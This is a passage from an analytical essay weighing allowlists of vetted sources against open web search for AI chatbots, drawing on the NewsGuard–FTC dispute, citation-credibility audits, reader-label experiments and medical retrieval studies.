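The approved outlets caused a bigger problem by dismissing the lab-leak theory too confidently. When Senator Tom Cotton raised it in February 2020, the Washington Post described it as already debunked, and it did not correct the article until 2021. A chatbot that summarised most reputable coverage would have repeated that false certainty. NewsGuard made similar mistakes. In 2021 it apologised because some of its write-ups of news sites had wrongly called the lab leak a conspiracy theory or confused it with the claim that the virus was man-made. It corrected about 20 of them.

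The health list would have done worse, offering little support for the lab-leak theory until spring 2021, more than a year into the pandemic. A list of US government sites would have a different problem now, because in April 2025 the White House published a page presenting a lab leak as the true origin of Covid-19.

None of this makes the theory true. To judge how much such cases should count against allowlists, we would also need to know how many dismissed claims are still considered false. I don't know of a good count, but Facebook's policy is a small illustration. In February 2021 the company gave four examples of false claims it would remove: that COVID-19 was man-made, that vaccines didn't work, that catching the disease was safer than getting vaccinated, and that vaccines were toxic or caused autism. It stopped removing the first in May, but the other three are still false as general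 claims.

We can't calculate a rate from four examples that Facebook chose, but they do show the trade-off. An open search in 2020 would have found more arguments for a lab leak, but also more pages claiming that 5G masts spread Covid-19. Even with a list, a chatbot could have avoided the worst error by reporting how weak the evidence was on both sides instead of repeating the word "debunked".

### The same list in many products

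A mistake by one chatbot matters less if other chatbots don't share it. Suppose two chatbots each wrongly exclude 5% of good sites. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of good sites will be missing from both. If they use the same list, the figure is 5%, and a reader who checks one against the other won't discover the missing sites. Real lists wouldn't be fully independent, because raters read much of the same press, but some errors in one list should still be absent from another.

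Brendan Carr, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, made the political version of this argument in a letter to the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Google's parent company. Carr (2024) noted that NewsGuard worked with web browsers, social media companies and advertising agencies and sold products for AI systems. He thought a wrong or biased judgement by NewsGuard could affect publishers through all of these at once.

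For now, this is mostly a future risk. NewsGuard told the court that it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. The NewsGuard labels in ChatGPT and Gemini don't stop either system from using a page. A shared list also has the advantage that when its keeper corrects an error, every product that uses the list can get the correction. If the same error were in ten private rankings, ten companies would each have to find and fix it.

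### The dispute over NewsGuard

The US government's dispute with NewsGuard began over its role in advertising. Advertisers use its ratings to avoid placing automated ads beside false or embarrassing material, so a low score can cost a site money. Newsmax, a conservative cable channel with a low score, has attacked the company since 2022. After Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in 2023, House committees opened investigations, and the staff of one committee accused NewsGuard of bias the next year.

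In his letter of November 13, 2024, Carr called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" that must be "completely dismantled". He accused it of rating Chinese state propaganda above some American publications, penalising sites that reported on the lab-leak theory, and applying its criteria unevenly. He also asked the four companies to list every product that used NewsGuard, and suggested that relying on it might not count as acting in "good faith" under Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from many lawsuits over content. Four days later, Trump named Carr the next FCC chairman.

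Broadband Breakfast's *Fact-Checking Group Rebuts FCC's Carr Over 'False Reports'* (2024) quotes NewsGuard's reply that every statement about it in Carr's letter was false. That seems too sweeping, given NewsGuard's apology over the lab leak. On bias, the company answers that it scores Fox News higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. It has also faced opposition from the left-leaning site Consortium News, which sued it in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case in 2025, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion. But either side can pick examples that suit it, so a few pairs of outlets can't settle whether the ratings lean one way overall.

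In CDT's *Group Letter to FCC Chairman Carr* (2025), civil-liberties groups told Carr that threatening platforms' legal protection to make them end their partnerships with NewsGuard was "more censorial" than the practices he criticised.

The FTC then took over. On May 20, 2025, under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, it sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 parts covered the company's ratings, methods, customers and finances back to its founding in 2018. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had used shared lists to coordinate boycotts of certain publishers. An advertiser may decide on its own to avoid a site, but an agreement among competitors to do so can break antitrust law.

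That September the FTC approved a merger between the advertising giants Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that they limit their use of ratings like NewsGuard's. The condition used the broad definition of political viewpoints described above, which the FTC had added after Newsmax and others complained that the first draft might not work.

NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 40,000 pages but sued it on February 6, 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. It cited Ferguson's 2025 remark that regulators can cost a company a lot of money, so the easiest course is "Do what we say". It also said its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

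Ferguson defended the FTC in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands still outstanding, that the costs were a normal part of an investigation, and that the company had not shown any change in what it published. He added that the order on Omnicom did not name NewsGuard and applied to any similar service.

In April 2026 the FTC and eight states settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlements bar the companies from directing ads according to ratings of accuracy or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC described the settlements as ending collusion among the largest agencies (FTC, 2026), while UPI reported that the companies admitted no wrongdoing.

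The next day the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC told the court that the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard" behind the demand. This is in tension with Ferguson's argument that the FTC had not singled the company out. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse, because more agencies could no longer use its ratings by default.

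Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the FTC, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard can ask again, and it appealed at once. In August 2025, another judge had blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and called the case a "straightforward First Amendment violation". The FTC appealed that ruling.

Harm was still the issue in early October 2026, when appeals judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what the investigation and the merger settlement had done to the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Meanwhile, the FTC has finalised its orders with Omnicom, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu and announced a similar proposed order with a fifth agency, Havas.

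These orders restrict advertising agencies, so an AI company can still use NewsGuard's ratings to choose its sources. But the dispute supports the civil libertarians' fear about relying on a single list, because a government could change what many chatbots can read by pressuring only one company.

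## The case for open search with labels or reader choice

Some critics of allowlists would let an AI system search the whole web. They agree that a medical journal deserves more trust than an anonymous blog, but they object to excluding the blog before anyone has read it. An obscure site sometimes has the only useful page on a subject. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he had come across misinformation that had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot found the debunking and explained it to him. A list of well-known English-language publishers would have excluded that page. An unreliable site can also be the best source on what its owner claims. Anyone who wants to know what the Kremlin is telling Russians about a battle needs a system that can read TASS, the Russian state news agency.

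An AI search product without a list of trusted sites still needs a way to sort reliable pages from unreliable ones. The model could assess each page as it reads, the software could show a reliability rating beside each source, or readers could choose their own sources. A product can combine all three methods, but they have different weaknesses.

### Letting the model judge

This option requires the least work from readers, because the model sorts the sources before readers see them. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested how good the resulting sources are. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six ways, sometimes as a user checking the claim and sometimes as a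 believer looking for confirmation. They graded the cited sites, mostly with news outlet ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

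Clearly bad sources made up a small share of citations, but GPT-5 cited so many pages that about one answer in seven included a disinformation site. The user's attitude also affected what some assistants cited. GPT-4o's share of non-credible citations was 1.8% for the fact-checking user and 2.7% for the believer, while Perplexity's share hardly changed.

An assistant can cite a bad page to reject it, so Vykopal and colleagues also checked which sources supported each factual statement. For all four assistants, non-credible sources supported fewer than 1.5% of the statements. But when Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer were supported by such sources.

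More reasoning seems to raise the share of credible citations. GPT-5 switched automatically to its slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations, and 85.8% of its citations in those were credible, against 69.8% in the rest. Because GPT-5 selected which conversations used this mode, the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways. But the gap appeared in all five topics, so the mix of topics can't be the whole explanation.

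This was a fairly easy test, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. In about 89% of conversations, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site, which they couldn't do for a rumour that fact-checkers hadn't covered yet. The results also combine the model's judgement with the search engine's ranking. Perplexity may have cited better pages because its model rejected the bad ones or because its index never returned them. The researchers also needed somebody's ratings to grade the assistants, so relying on the model's judgement does not entirely avoid the argument over who rates the sites.

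### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong may still be better than what people would otherwise use. NPR tested this in July 2026 by comparing six chatbots with four search engines. NewsGuard supplied fact-checks of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true.

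One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the premise. Overall, they succeeded about three-quarters of the time, so their failure rate was close to the 28.79% that NewsGuard reported from its own audits in May and called "alarming". The two tests used different prompts and scoring, but much of the difference in tone arises because NewsGuard compared the chatbots only with a perfect score, while NPR also compared them with search engines, which did worse.

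For that comparison, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This standard was generous to search engines because one good link was enough to pass, even if most readers would never open it.

AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how the models used the pages rather than from avoiding propaganda sites. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Supporters of open search hope for this kind of judgement, and a reader learns more from it than from an answer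 that leaves out the Chinese reports.

Other answers were less helpful. Meta AI treated a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a real article in the magazine Le Point and gave no warning until the sixth paragraph. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. These sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been few good sources for those questions.

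The short AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Summaries may do worse because they have to appear almost at once, which leaves less time to search and reason than a chatbot has. People see these summaries without asking for them, and Google's users can't turn them off. The test therefore supports relying on a good chatbot's judgement, but not on that of every AI product that searches the web.

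### How a page can fool a model

A model's judgement is least useful when a bad source looks rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company had kept. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics. It might give a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400 customers. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, when it should be about 3.5.

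When the researchers showed the models this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models named the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They did much worse on a subtler error in a marketing example, which the best model caught only 23% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim, so even here they were not very selective.

When the same claim appeared among three conflicting ones, the models mostly stopped applying their knowledge. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it adopted the suspect source's figure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 when the statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method gave a source about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid ones.

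Sometimes a model's reasoning identified the problem, but its answer still relied on the suspect source. In one case, an analyst put customer retention at 49% with an absurdly narrow interval, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the interval as suspicious, but the model still estimated retention at 52% to 55%.

Telling the models to think critically had almost no effect. A checklist of the exact statistical checks reduced some models' reliance on the impossible numbers, but it also reduced their reliance on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems a little too strong for two of the models. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's reliance fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04. But whoever wrote the checklist already knew what was wrong with the numbers, which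 the operator of a real search tool would not.

The models read messages from colleagues rather than web pages, so they could not use a site's name or reputation. Newer models may also do better. Still, the result suggests that a propagandist's fake study with precise figures might sway a model even when three better sources contradict it. Technical jargon that didn't fit the subject was less effective, giving a source little more influence than a bare assertion. An allowlist would keep the propagandist's page out, but it would do nothing about impossible statistics in an approved journal.

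### Showing readers a label

A reliability label leaves the final judgement to the reader. NewsGuard adds its labels to ChatGPT and Gemini through a browser extension that costs $4.95 a month. When ChatGPT cited TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, the extension displayed the agency's score of 15 out of 100 and the advice to "proceed with maximum caution". Only people who have installed the extension see the labels, and they probably care more than most about where their news comes from. The readers who most need the warning may therefore be the least likely to see it.

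Readers pay little attention to sources in AI answers. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) cites a Pew study finding that people clicked on a source in Google's AI summaries in only 1% of visits. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which participants hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates for any system tested. Most were satisfied with the answers, even from systems with less accurate references. A score beside the link saves readers a click, but they still have to look at the score.

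Citations can also reassure people who never check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. A low score beside a link could reduce this unearned trust.

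The best test of whether reliability labels change behaviour predates chatbots. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2020 experiment in which a random group of Americans were encouraged to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put green or red shields beside links in search results and social media feeds. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968. After about three weeks, the labels had made no detectable difference on average to how much unreliable news people read, how many false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement they believed, or how much they trusted the media.

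The labels had no overall effect partly because most people had little room to improve. More than 65% of those tracked had visited no unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth who read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were working and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free trial ended. That could mean people had learned which sites to avoid. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers added this analysis after finding no overall effect, and a tenth of the sample is fewer than 100 people.

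Labels might matter more in a chatbot, because it picks the sites for its users. In 2020 people mostly chose their own sites and chose fairly well, but nearly half the chatbot answers in NewsGuard's midterm audit cited a partisan site posing as local news. Someone would need to repeat the experiment with chatbots to find out.

Experiments in artificial settings give more encouraging results. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports that credibility information in a simulated social media feed helped people tell true posts from false ones and made them engage less with misinformation. But part of the reasoning was that people don't want to damage their reputation by sharing something dubious, and that concern doesn't apply to someone reading a chatbot's answer alone. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants to pick the more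 trustworthy of two AI answers, one of which was objectively better. Explanations, such as which sources an answer used, steered people towards the better one, though clear writing and their existing beliefs also swayed them. The participants had been told to judge trustworthiness, unlike most people who ask a chatbot a question.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, came closer to ordinary use. They showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw source icons or a confidence rating under the answer, and some saw neither. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. The indicators changed these ratings only slightly, and they didn't affect people's trust once they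 learned whether the answer was right. The lack of effect at that point matters less for labels, since people don't need a warning about an answer they already know is wrong. The small effect on the earlier ratings is a bigger problem, although these icons only identified sources and didn't rate them.

A good score can mislead even an attentive reader, because it rates the cited site, not the sentence that cites it. NPR reports a study in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. NewsGuard's extension covers a little over 13,000 sites, and readers could take the lack of a warning on an unrated site as a good sign. Aslett and colleagues cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made unmarked headlines seem more accurate.

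### Letting readers choose their own sources

If readers choose their own sources, nobody has to agree on a list. The largest system of this kind is Google's Preferred Sources. Readers tap a star beside Top Stories, the news section of Google's search results, and pick the outlets they want to see there more often (Google, *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages*, 2026).

In May 2026 Google extended the feature to AI Overviews, its summaries above search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. At first it only added a "Preferred" badge to chosen sites that were already in the answer, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode and AI Overviews will highlight your Preferred Sources*. The badge was therefore another label, based on the reader's opinion instead of a journalist's. Google said it was working on using these choices to rank sources in its AI features, which would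 give readers some influence over the content of the answers.

Google has kept expanding its Preferred Sources list. *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a test of a button that lets people edit their list from the citations beside an AI answer. *Google Merges Preferred Sources & Discover Follows Into Favorites* (Southern, 2026) reported on December 1 that Google was combining the list with the sites people follow in Discover, its personalised feed. The combined feature, Favorites, will also apply to AI answers. These lists are soft preferences, unlike the hard filters that developers can set.

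The main argument for reader choice is autonomy. *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* (Loew, 2026) describes Google's tools as offering "even more control over your experience". A conservative who distrusts NewsGuard doesn't have to accept its scores, and a government couldn't change everyone's preferences by investigating one ratings company. The government could still pressure Google, which decides how much those preferences count.

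Reader choice can also include far more outlets than a team of raters could review. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May* that people had selected 600,000 different sources by August, about 50 times as many as NewsGuard AI uses. But that total would include a blog chosen only by its author, so it doesn't show how much small outlets benefit. Southern (2026) argues in *Preferred Sources & AI Mode Are Creating Filter Bubbles* that the feature rewards publishers readers already trust. If so, a new site faces much the same difficulty as with an allowlist, except that it must win over many readers instead of one reviewer.

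The other worry is that people will choose only outlets they agree with. Newspaper readers have always been able to do this, but someone who buys a left-wing paper knows where its articles come from. An AI answer drawn mostly from three left-wing papers could look like a summary of everything published on the subject. Google's totals don't show whether individual readers pick outlets from one side or several, so it is unclear how often this would happen. The danger is small while the choice only adds a badge, but it will grow if Google gives readers' preferences a lot of weight in ranking.

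Readers also need to know something about the outlets they choose. A resident of Kalamazoo who wanted more local news could easily add the Kalamazoo Beacon without noticing that all its stories were about one candidate, and Google would mark it as a preferred source. Google gives publishers a button for asking readers to add them, and a partisan site could use it just as a real newspaper could. Readers can't add only one subdirectory of a site, so a newspaper's opinion pages may come with its news.

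Choosing sources is even harder for medical questions, because most people have some idea which newspapers they trust but few have an opinion about medical journals. Someone who asks about the side effects of semaglutide may never have heard of ClinicalTrials.gov and is unlikely to add it to a list of favourites.

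## Whether restriction makes medical answers more accurate

For medical questions, experts could choose the sources instead. In their neurology test, Masanneck and colleagues checked directly whether this helps by asking one model the same questions twice, once with the whole web to search and once with only the approved sites.

### The neurology test

The team used 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology. Half were factual, and half were about what to do for a particular patient. On March 18, 2025, they asked three Perplexity models each question four times with open search and four times with search limited to the academy's site and its journals' site. They also asked OpenEvidence, a search service for doctors, each question four times. Two neurologists rated the answers correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third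 settled disagreements.

The table shows how many of each system's 520 answers were correct.

| System | Open web | Two permitted sites | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 314 (60.4%) | 406 (78.1%) | 92 |
| Sonar-Pro | 415 (79.8%) | 456 (87.7%) | 41 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 422 (81.2%) | 463 (89.0%) | 41 |
| OpenEvidence (own index) | – | 429 (82.5%) | – |

The list helped all three Perplexity models, and it helped the weakest most. Restricting Sonar's search improved its answers almost as much as upgrading to Sonar-Pro, which can take in more sources at once.

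The gain was smaller in the two stronger models, Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, and came mostly from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones. Their share of wrong answers hardly changed. Sonar gave wrong answers 11.7% of the time with open search, and the list cut that by about a third. The improvement in the stronger models is still useful, but the case for vetted sources in medicine rests on preventing harm, and the raters put potentially harmful answers in the "wrong" category.

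Masanneck and colleagues also checked which sources the answers cited. When a Sonar answer cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, its odds of a higher rating halved, and when it cited an AAN page, they roughly doubled. For Sonar-Pro, only AAN citations made a significant difference, and for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source did.

This is only a correlation, though supporters of open search could take it as a sign that a strong model can read a health blog without being misled. A model may turn to blogs when it can't find anything better, and those questions may be harder anyway. And if bad sources weren't hurting Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, something else must explain the 41 extra correct answers it gave with the list. Perhaps the list led the search straight to the right guideline, which an open search might have ranked below other respectable pages.

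The study's main limitation is that the researchers knew in advance that the list contained the answers. It therefore shows how much a list can help when it covers every question, but not what happens when the approved sites have nothing useful.

Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole gain. They note that they had partly paraphrased the guidelines, that no system came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature more widely, did about as well as the restricted models. I think the last point counts against them. OpenEvidence gave only seven more correct answers than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro did with the open web, and 34 fewer than the same model did with the two sites. If the benefit came from excluding unprofessional sources, OpenEvidence should have had it too. The comparison is loose because the systems run on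 different models, but it fits the idea that access to the right two sites mattered more than excluding unprofessional sources.

They suggest a good way to check, which is to ask the same AAN questions with a list of European neurology guidelines.

### When the approved source has no answer

A Japanese study of cancer information included questions that its approved source couldn't answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao built three versions of a chatbot on each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One version could use only the Cancer Information Service, a website that Japan's National Cancer Center writes and reviews. Another used the top results of a Google search, and the third had no documents.

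The team asked the chatbots 62 questions in Japanese. The Cancer Information Service covered 31 of them. The other 31 came from common concerns on Yahoo Japan's question-and-answer site, and the team had checked that the service did not cover them. In the prompt, the team instructed every chatbot to say so if it didn't know the answer.

A clinician then checked the answers for hallucinations and consulted a second clinician about unclear cases. The definition was broader than usual, covering unsupported claims that could cause medical harm as well as invented names and false statements. For example, when asked which mushroom was most effective against cancer, both Google-based chatbots named the turkey tail, which counted as a hallucination.

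| Chatbot | Declined | Answered with a hallucination | Answered without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, vetted site | 40 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-4, Google | 32 | 8 | 22 |
| GPT-4, no documents | 0 | 23 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5, vetted site | 32 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 12 | 14 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 0 | 25 | 37 |

On the questions that the vetted site covered, GPT-4's hallucination rate was 0% with that site and 6% with Google, and GPT-3.5's was 6% and 10%. The gap was much wider on the other 31 questions. The chatbots using the vetted site declined to answer any of them, while those using Google hallucinated on 19% (GPT-4) and 35% (GPT-3.5).

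Even those percentages understate how often the Google chatbots' answers contained hallucinations, because they include questions the chatbots declined to answer. GPT-3.5 with Google answered 22 of the uncovered questions and hallucinated in 11, so half the answers a patient received would have contained something false or unsupported.

Using the vetted site, GPT-4 had a low error rate but left 65% of all the questions unanswered, including nine whose answers were on the site. Nishisako and colleagues suspect that the software failed to find the right text.

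Whether restriction was worthwhile depends on the model. With GPT-4, the vetted site and Google each produced 22 answers without a hallucination, but Google produced eight more with one, so restriction had no overall disadvantage. With GPT-3.5, Google produced eight more answers without a hallucination but 12 more with one. Someone who thinks a hallucination about cancer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a sound answer does good should still prefer the vetted site, and most doctors would probably consider the harm much greater than that. Some of the answers without a hallucination were also too vague to be much use.

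A refusal can do harm too. A patient who asks about mushrooms and is told only that the text has no information may go and ask someone who sells them. GPT-3.5 with the vetted site gave a more helpful refusal when asked about hospitals for bile duct cancer in Sapporo. It replied that it had no information, but suggested a cancer support centre whose staff could help. Only 18 of the 116 refusals in the study included this kind of help.

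These are old models, and the results may not hold in other languages. Nishisako and colleagues cite earlier research that found harmful information about cancer treatment was common on Japanese websites. A list of trusted sites should help more there than where an ordinary search mostly returns hospitals and charities. Half the questions also came from the vetted site, which gives it some of the advantage that the AAN sites had in the neurology test.

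### Adding good documents and removing bad ones

A restricted system, unlike a plain chatbot, has documents to read, but the list is responsible only for keeping it from reading other documents.

In the Japanese study, the effect of adding search can be roughly separated from the effect of restricting it. GPT-4's hallucinations fell from 23 to eight when it was given Google results, and to zero when it was restricted to the vetted site. GPT-3.5's fell from 25 to 14 with Google and to two with the vetted site. Open search therefore accounted for about two-thirds of GPT-4's improvement and about half of GPT-3.5's. Part of the improvement at both steps came from the models declining to answer more questions.

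Many studies of medical chatbots measure only the two effects together, and some of their most impressive results provide little evidence about allowlists. The best recent example is a German benchmark by Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions from Germany's national guideline on cancer of the mouth and gave them to five models, with and without passages that their software had retrieved from the guideline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the guideline's own. With the passages, the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. Every model improved, including GPT-5, which went from 28% to 4%.

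Accuracy improved less evenly. On a five-point scale, Mistral Small 3.2 gained 0.94 points, Qwen3 gained 0.86 and GPT-OSS gained 0.72. The two strongest models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, gained only 0.36 and 0.30, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both started above 4, so they had less room to improve. But on another 25 questions from the same guideline, GPT-5 gained 0.64 points, which was significant. Evidently, even strong models can benefit from a document when the questions depend heavily on it.

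Three surgeons also scored the answers. They were not supposed to know which ones had used the guideline, but when asked to guess, they were right 98.5% of the time. Vollmer and colleagues therefore gave the surgeons' scores less weight. They admit that the AI judge may share the surgeons' bias, because they had checked its scores against theirs.

The comparison is a bigger problem for the argument about lists, because the models without the guideline had no documents at all. The fall from 42% to 4% therefore can't show that keeping out other websites helped. The guideline is free online, and GPT-5 might have found it with an ordinary search. Seventeen of the 50 questions also asked about the strength of the guideline's recommendations or its rating of the evidence, which a model that hasn't seen the text can only guess. A model could also lose marks for correctly following another country's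 guideline.

Another result suggests that finding the right passage matters most. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, it scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations. When software had to find the passages, DeepSeek scored 4.44, even though the software searched only one approved document. An allowlist can make the right passage easier to find by removing competing pages, but better search software could do the same without excluding anything.

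Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, also measured the effect of adding documents, using more than 20,000 questions they built from guidelines and systematic reviews (which pool the results of many studies). Giving the models the top three articles from PubMed raised accuracy by 23%. Without the articles, the models correctly answered about 90% of questions from structured guidelines but only 50% to 60% of those from systematic reviews, and all of them had difficulty when the evidence was ambiguous. A list of good journals won't remove that ambiguity, because good journals often publish the conflicting studies.

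### What the clinical products search

Doctors already use AI products with restricted sources. OpenEvidence is probably the best known, and the company estimates that 40% of physicians use it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Its competitors include UpToDate Expert AI, built by the publisher of a reference work for doctors, and Prof. Valmed, a German system that the European Union has certified as a medical device.

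OpenEvidence has disclosed only part of how it works. A product review titled *OpenEvidence* cites the company's co-founder, Daniel Nadler, as saying that it trained the system only on material it had the right to use, at first from US agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, and later from publishers that licensed their work, including the New England Journal of Medicine. The system may search different material when a doctor asks a question. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* says both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI draw only from clinical sources. Masanneck and colleagues could find no detailed technical information about OpenEvidence and had to assume that it uses some kind of approved index.

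OpenEvidence does have a good record on invented references. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which medical librarians asked six AI tools for articles on two topics in August and September 2024. OpenEvidence invented none, while the librarians could not find 70% of the articles ChatGPT cited. But only 3% of Perplexity's citations were invented, even though it searches the open web. The librarians did not check whether the tools' answers were accurate.

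### Clinical products against general chatbots

Products that restrict their sources did worse than general chatbots in two of the three main comparisons published in 2026. This suggests that restricting sources is not enough to make medical answers better.

*AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared treatment plans that OpenEvidence, Prof. Valmed and ChatGPT-5 Thinking wrote for 20 fictional patients. Seven specialists from different German university hospitals ranked the plans without knowing which system had written them, and put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 on a five-point safety scale, against 2.9 for OpenEvidence and 2.6 for Prof. Valmed.

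ChatGPT's plans were also longer, averaging 927 words, against 322 for OpenEvidence and 419 for Prof. Valmed. ChatGPT took 159 seconds to write a plan, while OpenEvidence took nine. The specialists may have preferred thoroughness, and OpenEvidence might do better if it spent longer on each case. The researchers ran the test in August and September 2025, so all three products have probably changed since.

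The second comparison, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), caused a public dispute. The 2025 version reported that GPT-5 and other general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published an updated version with newer models in June 2026. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, TechTarget reports scores of 97.4% for Gemini, 94.2% for GPT and 90.2% for Claude, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades written answers to health questions, where GPT scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6.

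Peer reviewers objected that the general models' training data might have included the answers to these public tests. In response, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and 12 physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The general models did better on these questions too. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of asking for access to its system to build a competing product, and of hiding this conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, told Spichak that the researchers stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the rules required. UpToDate complained that the sample of real questions was small and that nobody could reproduce the results, because the researchers had published only some of the questions.

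OpenEvidence won the third comparison. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. The competitors were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search on. In blind comparisons, 149 physicians chose between pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins was 24.7 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude and Gemini lost about as often as they won, and GPT-5.5 did worst. GPT-5.5 also wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

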